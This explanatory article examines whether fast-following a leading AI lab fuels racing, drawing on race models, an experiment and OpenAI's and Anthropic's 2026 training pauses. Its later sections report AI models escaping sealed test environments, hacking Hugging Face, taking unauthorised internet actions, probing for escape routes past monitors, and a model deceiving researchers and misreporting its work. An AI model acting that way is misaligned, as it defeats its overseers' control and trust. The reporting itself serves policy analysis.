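# Whether fast-following a leading AI lab's releases intensifies racing

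## What fast-following is and why it is disputed

Fast-following is a strategy in which a company lets a rival release a new product and then quickly matches it, so that the rival bears the cost and risk of going first. In artificial intelligence, the term "fast follower" is used more narrowly for a developer that matches the most capable released models within weeks or months but does not try to exceed them. Some people concerned with AI safety have seen this as a responsible way to run an AI company (a "lab", in the industry's usage), because the follower offers customers little that they could not already buy. Others hold that a close follower still speeds up the field by making it harder for the leader to slow down. Most of the argument has been about Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, whose founders left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over safety concerns.

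The leader is the developer whose released models are the most capable at a given time. Its margin, or lead, is its distance from the nearest rival, measured either in capability, as a difference in test scores, or in time, as the months the rival needs to catch up. Time is the more useful measure in this dispute because what matters is how long the leader could pause and still be ahead when it resumed.

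Released capability is what a developer's public models can do. Internal capability is what its unreleased models can do, and the two can differ widely. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a technical and safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model up to then, but kept the model from the public because of its skill at cyberattacks. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that only selected partners got access. In August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it trains and tests without intending to release them. One lab's lead over another can therefore be measured in released models or in internal ones, and outsiders can observe only the released lead with any confidence. A lab that trails by four months in released models might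 be level with the leader internally, or a year behind.

"Racing" is also a broad term, covering four responses that a developer can make to its rivals: faster research, earlier release, more spending, and less safety effort (the time, computing power and staff that go into making a model safe and testing it). A follower could easily affect one of these without affecting another. A leader with a finished but unreleased model can respond to a matching release within weeks by releasing it, without changing its research, though it may cut some testing to do so. Spending depends partly on investors, who might respond to a second credible lab by putting new money into the field, or by splitting between two labs what they would have given to one. A leader whose researchers and chips are already working at full capacity cannot respond by doing research faster.

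### The charge

Critics of fast-following rarely set their argument out in full. Spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The follower matches the leader's released models within weeks or months.
2. The leader's margin is therefore smaller than it would have been without the follower.
3. A leader with a small margin cannot afford to slow down, for instance to spend three more months testing a model.
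4. Therefore the field moves faster.

Step 1 is true of any successful fast follower by definition. Step 2 is a claim about a counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens with the follower and what would have happened without it. If a leader has one rival two months behind and another three months behind, removing the nearer rival extends its lead by only one month, which gives it little room to slow down. How much a given follower matters therefore depends on the measured gaps between labs, especially the gap between the follower and the next lab behind it.

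Step 3 conflates the leader's ability to slow down with its willingness to do so, and both are needed. If the leader would have used a wide margin only to get further ahead, shrinking the margin does not reduce safety. It is also unclear why a fast follower in particular should frighten the leader, because a developer that does not try to exceed the leader will only catch up during a pause and then wait. A leader that fears a fast follower must therefore either doubt that it will hold back or expect to lose something once the two are level, such as customers and the power to set prices.

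The inference from step 3 to step 4 is weaker than it looks. Step 3 implies only that the leader doesn't slow down where it otherwise would have, which may be harmful in itself. But people who say that a follower fuels the race usually make a stronger claim, that the leader works harder or releases sooner than it would have alone, and steps 1 to 3 don't establish that.

### The defence

Some defenders of close followers deny step 3, saying that the leader would race anyway, and some deny step 2, saying that other followers exist. One can also accept the whole chain and weigh the benefits of close following against the harm, arguing that a second lab at the frontier (the level of the most capable current models) prevents a monopoly over a powerful technology, and that a careful lab at the frontier has influence over how everyone else builds.

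Anthropic's chief executive has defended his company along these lines. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that abstaining from AI either denies people its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian states, and that rushing it is reckless. He described Anthropic's course as a middle way that would make companies compete on safety, a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he added that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, so when "a sizable number of actors" can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously.

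These replies are in tension. If several other followers are close behind the leader, no single follower is needed to prevent a monopoly. And if the leader ignores its rivals when it sets its pace, it is unclear why it would follow a rival's example on safety. A defender of fast-following needs to argue either that a follower can also have influence through legislators and customers, or that a leader already moving at full speed might still copy a safety practice that takes little effort, both of which are possible.

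### What Anthropic wrote and what others heard

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and held it back. In *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023), its main public account of that decision, the company wrote that it chose "to prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments", and that it had begun deploying Claude now that the gap between the model and the public state of the art was smaller. Read literally, a smaller gap means that Claude may still have been ahead of its public rivals when it was released.

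The same document contains the words that come closest to a promise. Anthropic explained that it generally does not publish research on making models more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". About showing what its models could do, it said only that it aimed "to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". Anthropic did not commit in this passage to matching rivals and never exceeding them.

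Anthropic's caution reflected a trade-off. It argued that some dangers and some safety methods appear only in large models, so safety researchers need to work on such models. It wanted to avoid both a situation in which "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies" and one in which the most careful researchers only study systems far behind the frontier. This is a good reason to have strong models in-house but a weaker reason to sell them. However, Anthropic added that a lab must also learn to build safety research into real systems, and sales presumably help pay for the next model.

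CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published a brief on costly signals, which are statements or actions that would hurt the sender if it backed down. The brief presented the late release of Claude as a sign that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT had apparently set off. It is less clear whether the delay slowed anyone else. On LessWrong, a forum where much of this argument took place, one commenter estimated a probability of about 30 per cent that someone at OpenAI had seen or heard of a Claude demonstration and that this had helped to prompt ChatGPT. This was a guess, unsupported by any document. Still, withholding a release does not prevent a rival from hearing about the model and reacting to it.

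In private, Amodei seems to have gone further than his company did in print. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly came away from a conversation with him believing there was a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen recalled a talk in October 2022 from which he gathered that Anthropic would train frontier models for research but "only release access to second-best models", catching up after someone else had moved first. This matches the definition of fast-following above almost exactly, but it is a listener's summary, posted more than a year after the event. Amodei's recorded remarks are softer. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast he said "we shouldn't be racing ahead". In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he said that Anthropic "didn't cause the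 big acceleration" around ChatGPT, and that it had since done a lot "to stay on the frontier".

The dispute intensified in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and described it as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Willison (2024), in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, observed that the scores Anthropic reported for the model consistently beat those of OpenAI's GPT-4, which no other model had managed in about a year. Critics on LessWrong accused Anthropic of breaking its word, or at least of leaving a convenient misunderstanding uncorrected while safety-minded people funded and joined the company.

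It was unclear whether Opus had passed the frontier. Anthropic's comparison mostly used the original GPT-4, and a footnote acknowledged higher reported scores for a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo. A forum member who compiled the figures found GPT-4 Turbo ahead on every test with results for both models, but some users found Opus better at coding. People who agreed on what the rule was could therefore disagree on whether Anthropic had kept it, which is a weakness in a rule meant to restrain racing.

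On whether there had been a promise, one Anthropic employee wrote that the things he had heard from colleagues about releases were "not commitments, just general thoughts about strategy". Another forum member later reported asking Anthropic directly and being told that it had no policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond it. Critics also cited a leaked pitch to investors, which forecast that the companies with the best models of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Branwen replied that a lab can be far ahead in what it trains and still release only its second-best model, which is consistent with the pitch but would be an odd plan to present to investors.

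The public statements cited in the dispute contain no promise to stay behind. Private accounts make it fairly likely that Amodei described some such intention in 2022, whether or not he meant it to be binding. Whether it was a promise or an intention may matter less for racing than the fact that Anthropic published neither. A leading lab's willingness to slow down depends on what it believes about the lab behind it, and a private assurance to an investor cannot reassure a competitor.

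By then Anthropic had adopted a different test. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 made the training and release of models depend on how dangerous they were and what safeguards were in place. This was stricter than fast-following in that Anthropic could not justify releasing a dangerous model by pointing to a rival that had done so. But the policy also allowed Anthropic to release a model more capable than any on the market if it passed the test.

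### From follower to leader

Anthropic no longer fits the definition of a fast follower. In *The frontier race upset* (2026), Tech Brew put the company in "pole position" in August, after its second-quarter revenue reached $11.6 billion, compared with about $6.7 billion at OpenAI. The next month, Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic "is currently winning that AI race". Revenue is only indirect evidence of capability, but Anthropic is now often the leader, with followers of its own. Any estimate of its effect on the field has to include both its time as a follower and its later role as a leading rival.

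The two companies had also switched positions on caution. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some training of its unreleased Astra models and was slowing development, while Anthropic saw no need to slow its own training, Tech Brew reported. But in September Amodei said, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He was calling for pacing, which means deliberately limiting capability growth to a rate that safety work can match. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier lab, having labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and seeking coordination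 with authoritarian governments, without letting China overtake.

A lab with a small lead might want to slow down and ask its rivals to slow down too. A lab that only wanted to stay ahead might do the same, since a general slowdown tends to preserve the existing order.

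## Why a larger lead could let a developer be more careful

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a case in which only a developer with a long lead could be careful and still finish first. He supposed that a very advanced AI system needs six more months of work to keep it under control, and that this work can start only once the rest of the system is finished. A developer with an eight-month lead could do the work and still be first, but a developer with a two-month lead would probably fall behind a rival, perhaps one that skips the work.

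A lead also lets a developer accept a weaker product. Bostrom's example is a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far enough ahead could use the slow version while looking for a better method, but in a close race, a developer using the slow version would lose.

Bostrom argued that openness, meaning the free publication of code and research, would bring more developers close to the frontier, and that a larger pool is more likely to contain someone willing to go ahead without safeguards. A fast follower also narrows the gap behind the leader, but it adds only one developer to the pool. If that developer is careful, the pool is no more likely to contain a reckless one than before.

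In the six-month example, the harm a follower does depends on the length of the original lead. If half-finished control work is worthless, a follower that cuts the lead from eight months to seven does no harm, while one that cuts it from seven to five leaves too little time to finish the work. Cutting it from five to two changes nothing, because the leader could not have finished anyway.

### The model

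*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had earlier presented a mathematical model of a similar idea, in which safety rises steadily with the lead. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

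A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by a margin Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up has two options:

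- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI is safe with probability s, and the runner-up values that outcome at 1 − e, so it expects s(1 − e).
- It can undercut the leader. To make up the margin it has to choose a safety level just below s − Δ. It values its own safe win at 1, so it expects almost s − Δ.

Undercutting is worthwhile when s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ/e exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, with a shorter version of this reasoning.

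If e = 0.5 and the margin is 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster. The runner-up's expected payoff is then 0.4 whether or not it undercuts the leader, so it has no reason to undercut. With a margin of 0.1, the leader can only choose a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the leader tried to stay at 0.8, the runner-up could win with a safety level of almost 0.7 and expect much more than the 0.4 it would get by conceding.

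Both teams do badly in the close race, which has an expected value of 0.2 for the leader and 0.1 for the runner-up. If the runner-up had conceded from the start, the leader could have taken full precautions, and those values would have been 1 and 0.5. The leader would even prefer to take full precautions and lose to a runner-up with a safety level of 0.9, since that is worth 0.45 to it. But once the runner-up has dropped to just below 0.9, the leader can win again by trimming its own precautions slightly, the runner-up responds, and so on until the values fall to 0.2 and 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a ratchet. A small lead is dangerous in the model partly because the teams can't make binding promises, so neither can rely on the other to stop cutting precautions.

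Under the formula, a follower makes no difference if the leader's remaining margin is still large enough for complete safety. At e = 0.5, the leader needs a margin of at least 0.5, so a follower that cuts the margin from 0.9 to 0.6 does no harm. Enmity matters as much as the margin. At e = 0.1, a margin of 0.1 is enough for complete safety. The model's units don't correspond to months or test scores, so we can't tell whether a four-month lead is closer to 0.1 or 0.4.

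### What rivals know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues compared this case with one in which each team knows only its own capability, and with one in which no team knows even that. They drew the capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Since full precautions cost a team only 1 point, a high µ means that skill mostly decides the race and that cutting corners gains a team little. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster at e = 0.5:

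| µ | Teams | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Whether it is safer for teams to know all capabilities or only their own depends on µ. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low. Since the strongest team always wins, the winner takes risks only if all the teams are weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ rises. When teams know all the capabilities, the winner takes risks whenever a single rival is close behind, which is much more common.

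When capabilities are public, extra teams make the race more dangerous because they shrink the average gap between the top two. With n teams, that gap is µ/(n + 1), which is a third of the full range with two teams and a sixth with five. This is a statistical version of the critics' argument about followers. When teams know only their own capability and µ is high, extra teams make the race slightly safer because they are less likely to all be weak.

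In the private case, the leader cannot see how close its rival is, so a follower that matched the leader internally and kept quiet would not change the leader's safety level. Releasing a matching model would show the leader that it no longer has a lead.

How alarming this news is depends on how much a small advantage improves the chance of winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises the model for two states competing over a dangerous technology. The state with the higher score (capability minus safety) is more likely, but not certain, to win, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much more likely. With a score advantage of 0.1, a state wins about 52 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and about 99 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 50. When states learn each other's capabilities, those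 that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect outweighs the second unless decisiveness is high.

A more recent model supports the result on the number of teams. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms leads the firms to shift resources towards speed, which raises the industry's total speed and the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe. If this is right, a follower could add to the danger without bringing new resources into the field.

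### How far the model fits AI companies

In the model, a leader always uses its lead to improve safety because the model includes no other use for it. The model therefore supports the claim that a lead allows a developer to be more careful, but it doesn't show whether real leaders would choose to be.

In the model, each team also makes only one decision, and then the race ends. Real developers release one AI system after another, and they can use up a lead. A developer that is six months ahead and pauses for six months has no lead left when its next system needs testing, unless its rivals paused too. The model may therefore exaggerate the benefit of a given lead.

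When rivals can respond to each other over time, a close race is sometimes safer than one with a large lead. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when two states are highly hostile and the trailing state is fairly capable, the trailing state will gamble on a risky technology, so the shared risk falls if it catches up.

The assumption that the winner takes everything is also doubtful in the present AI market. Anthropic and OpenAI both took in billions of dollars in the second quarter of 2026, and a company that loses some sales by testing a model for three more months has not lost everything. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) studies a race of many rounds in which developers earn something in each round and the winner gets a large prize at the end.

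In the basic version of that race, how careful developers are depends largely on how near the prize is. If it is near and developers who ignore safety are 1.5 times as fast, unsafe development tends to spread until the risk of disaster reaches about 78 per cent, even though everyone would be better off with safe development once the risk exceeds about 33 per cent. If the prize is so distant that the earnings along the way matter more, developers may instead be more cautious than is good for society.

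People who worry about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could reply that the last stage of the race will be winner-takes-all, and that this is the stage that matters. Bostrom's argument is about that stage. On this view, a follower that is close behind today does harm only if it is still close at the end, or if it has already used up time the leader would have spent on safety research.

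The original model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. But a fast follower sells powerful AI systems too, and these could cause accidents or help criminals. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed this assumption and found that a race is more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter relative to the winner's.

The model's assumption that the runner-up wants to win is its worst fit with fast-following. A lab that only matches the leader says it isn't trying to win. If that is true, it will never undercut the leader on safety, and the leader can ignore it and respond to the next rival instead. Suppose that the follower is 0.1 behind and a third team, with an enmity of 0.5, is 0.3 behind. The third team limits the leader's safety level to 0.6, and the follower doesn't limit it at all. But if the leader thinks the follower wants to win as much as the third team does,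 the leader's safety level falls to 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but noted that it could vary between teams.

A follower is therefore harmless only if the leader believes it will hold back, and Anthropic never published a promise to hold back that a rival could have relied on.

### An experiment with paired players

None of these models shows how real people behave when they are ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them to play companies in a technological race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately. A player who chose it against a Safe opponent earned 2.4 units, and the opponent earned 0.6. The game lasted at least five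 rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who finished level split the prize.

Choosing Unsafe put only the player's own winnings at risk. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe lost everything with a probability of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and a winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. In the 10 per cent group, it was reasonable for both players to choose Unsafe throughout. Each could expect 45 units of prize money, compared with 50 if both chose Safe, but the higher earnings in each round more than made up the difference. In the 90 per cent group, two players who always chose Unsafe could each expect only 5 units of prize money.

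The researchers put their hypotheses on record before collecting data, and the results did not support them. They had predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that a player's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. Players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time, and their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

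The findings about being ahead or behind come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they had not committed to testing, so chance results are more likely. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 choices by 338 participants, using regressions in which a positive coefficient means a player was more likely to choose Unsafe.

The opponent's last move was the strongest predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. In the regression with the most variables, an Unsafe move by the opponent had a coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a player who was about level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an Unsafe move by the opponent.

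Being one step further ahead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), but only when both players had just chosen Safe. If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, a further coefficient of +0.466 (p = 0.011) brings the total to +0.170, so a larger lead went with slightly higher odds of choosing Unsafe. When Fernández Domingos and Han estimated a single effect of position for all players, it was +0.106 or +0.065, depending on whether they included the player's first move, and neither figure was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

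This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. Players who had just played safe seem to have become a little more careful as their lead grew, but players who had been cutting corners did not.

Even the finding about the opponent's last move depends on the method. The preregistered regression accounts for some pairs being more reckless overall than others. In that regression, the opponent's last move had a coefficient of only 0.282 (p = 0.057). The player's own last move mattered more, at −0.620, so players who had just chosen Unsafe tended to switch to Safe. Part of the apparent reaction to opponents may therefore reflect differences between reckless and careful pairs.

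This game also makes it hard to tell how a lead itself affects players. Both start level, and a player can only get ahead by choosing Unsafe more often than the opponent, so the players in front are disproportionately those who like to cut corners. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the lead comes from skill. A cleaner test would be to give some players a head start at random and see whether they play more safely. It would also help to compare players who have a close rival with players who have none, since everyone in this experiment faced one opponent under the same rules.

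The experiment gives some reason to think that people copy a rival's corner-cutting even when doing so might hurt them badly, but it cannot show how much a real AI company's caution would change if its lead shrank from six months to two. The players were anonymous and played for a few pounds in a session of about twenty minutes, and an accident hurt only the player who caused it. AI companies answer to investors and regulators, and their accidents can harm people outside the race.

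If the finding about opponents carries over to AI companies, a follower's conduct may matter as well as how closely it follows. A lab that matched the leader's models but visibly tested them with care might provoke less corner-cutting than a reckless lab equally close behind. However, the players saw after every round whether their opponent had chosen Safe or Unsafe, while AI companies see when a rival releases a model but usually have to guess how much testing it skipped.

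## Whether leading developers have used their lead to slow down

The case against fast followers depends on the assumption that a developer with a large lead would use part of it for safety. Some AI developers have written policies on how they would respond to a rival's progress. Since 2022 they have also delayed several releases and stopped some training, at times when their leads ranged from about a year to almost nothing.

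### Promises on paper

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

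The promise covered only what OpenAI would do if it fell behind, not what it would do with a lead of its own. A leading developer that trusted the promise could have slowed down without worrying that OpenAI would overtake it. But OpenAI would have decided for itself whether the other project was safety-conscious, and it left the details to "case-by-case agreements". It also wrote in the Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have the influence it wanted, so it did not plan to stay behind other developers before the final stage.

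OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* repeated the promise, but Euronews (2026) reports that OpenAI had abandoned it by April 2026. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution was to share the technology so broadly that nobody has the ring. Someone who believes this has little reason to help a single careful project finish first.

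OpenAI made a different allowance for rivals in its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tests models for dangerous capabilities. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while still developing it.

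OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires of itself if a rival releases a High or Critical model "without instituting comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

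A rival's carelessness triggers this clause, whatever the size of OpenAI's lead. A fast follower that protected its models as well as OpenAI does would not trigger it. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also prevents the cycle of undercutting on safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because OpenAI may lower its safeguards towards a careless rival's level but not below it. If every lab followed the same rule, none would go below the level the most careless lab had already reached, though that could still mean a large drop in protection.

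A careful follower might also affect OpenAI's safeguards. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning dangerous models that other companies have already released. OpenAI doesn't specify how much this risk counts.

Anthropic has gone further and made pausing depend on whether it is ahead. Its old Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under version 3.0, from February 2026, the pause applies only if Anthropic's leadership judges that the company is in front and that the danger is material. Anthropic argues that if "one AI developer paused development to implement safety measures"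 while others carried on without strong protections, the world could end up less safe (quoted in part in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

One of the people who had pushed for the change defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post says that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones, but that it was Anthropic's fault people thought it had committed to pausing even if others didn't.

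In Version 3.0, Anthropic comes close to conceding the critics' third step, that a leader with a small margin cannot risk slowing down, because a rival that closes the gap can release Anthropic from any obligation to pause. The policy gives weaker support to the idea that a comfortable lead produces caution. Being ahead is not enough to require a pause, and Anthropic itself judges how far ahead it is and how serious the danger is. A company that found its old promise too burdensome might well have written a similar condition.

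### OpenAI's year in front

OpenAI had a long lead with GPT-4. The company says it finished training the model in August 2022, and it released GPT-4 in March 2023 after about seven months of testing and safety work. No rival had released a comparable model by then, and none convincingly beat GPT-4's scores for about another year, as Willison observed when Claude 3 came out.

Those seven months are the best example of a developer with a wide lead taking its time, but OpenAI delayed only the release of GPT-4. Halfway through them, it launched ChatGPT, which ran on a weaker model. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have paused any research for safety reasons in the following year, while it was still ahead. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described a pause in August 2026 as the first time the company had paused any part of AI development in response to safety concerns.

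This counts against the critics' assumption, though not heavily. OpenAI may have seen nothing in the models of 2023 dangerous enough to stop for, and a lead that isn't needed for safety at one time could still be valuable later. Some evidence also supports the critics. By April 2025, with several rivals close to it, OpenAI had reportedly shortened its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. But OpenAI was also releasing models more often by then, and some were small updates that may have needed less testing.

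### A model that Anthropic kept back

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at cyberattacks, which is a clearer case of a leading developer showing restraint. Anthropic's lead is hard to measure in months. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased Astra model would reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* describes the threshold as the ability to find unknown software flaws and build attacks on them without human help. If Astra had only just matched Mythos Preview, Anthropic had been about four months ahead. But each company ran its own tests, and Astra may have had these skills for some time before the announcement.

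Anthropic restricted access to the model, but as late as August it saw no need to slow its own training. Its internal capability could therefore keep rising while the public had access only to weaker models.

Withholding a model slows a fast follower in the strict sense, because a lab that only matches released models has nothing new to match, but it doesn't slow a rival that is trying to win. OpenAI kept developing Astra and released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

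### Pauses in a close race

By then the two companies were so close that which one was leading depended on the measure. Anthropic had more revenue, but in November OpenAI claimed that its newest model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Both companies slowed down, even though the critics' argument implies that neither could risk it.

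OpenAI's pauses began after an accident in July, when some of its models got onto the internet from a test environment that was meant to be sealed and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been running the models without their usual safety guardrails. It immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then checked its research workloads one by one before letting them resume.

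More stops followed in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well, on the latest models the company planned to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs, and restarted it on 28 August. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold as its reasons.

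The delays affected research as well as release. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and on 18 August many of Astra's workloads had still not restarted. The company now also uses other AI systems to monitor its models for signs of attack or deception. This is a lasting burden, taking computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use to run. OpenAI would not have accepted all this if it were willing to drop any precaution that slowed it down.

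OpenAI was still in a hurry. Business Standard reported that Altman wrote of Astra on 7 August, "Given its cyber capabilities, we need a little longer to do this safely," and added, "But hopefully not too long." OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within about a month. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that at a briefing on the August pauses, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, described "an incredible feeling of urgency", partly to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". His remark could mean that OpenAI wanted good safeguards before rivals had similar models, or that it didn't expect rivals to wait.

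Rivals responded in different ways. Meta, whose recently released model had also broken into another organisation's computers, was apparently not slowing down. PYMNTS contrasted it with OpenAI in the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Anthropic disclosed at the end of August that it had paused reinforcement learning in some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, because Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, noted that the company had previously said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, presented the pause as Anthropic joining OpenAI.

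These pauses are a weaker test of the critics' claim than they seem, because both companies stopped some training in the same summer. If two close rivals stop for similar periods, neither loses much ground to the other. The companies don't appear to have agreed in advance to pause. Each was responding to its own accidents, which happened close together partly because the two companies had reached similar levels of capability at about the same time.

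### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused again in September after one of its research models used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The company contained the incident and suspended reinforcement learning on its most advanced models and its staff's use of them. It then had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its training environments. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

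OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that its agents had found no route to the internet that they "could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI has kept internet access off during training and intends to keep it off until it considers its safeguards adequate.

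OpenAI paused training but kept releasing products, including two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week after the incident. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, described the company as releasing models "at breakneck speed" that month. A lab can protect its sales during a short training pause by releasing models it has already finished, so 11 days without training may have very little effect on its sales.

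Giving up GPT-6.1 Astra was a bigger sacrifice for OpenAI. The company had planned to release the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, the model went beyond the tasks it had been given and tried to deceive researchers. OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done.

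OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, a few days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. Customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an improved Astra than they would have if the planned October release had gone ahead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the next day, gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of pacing and acknowledges that the company's new requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

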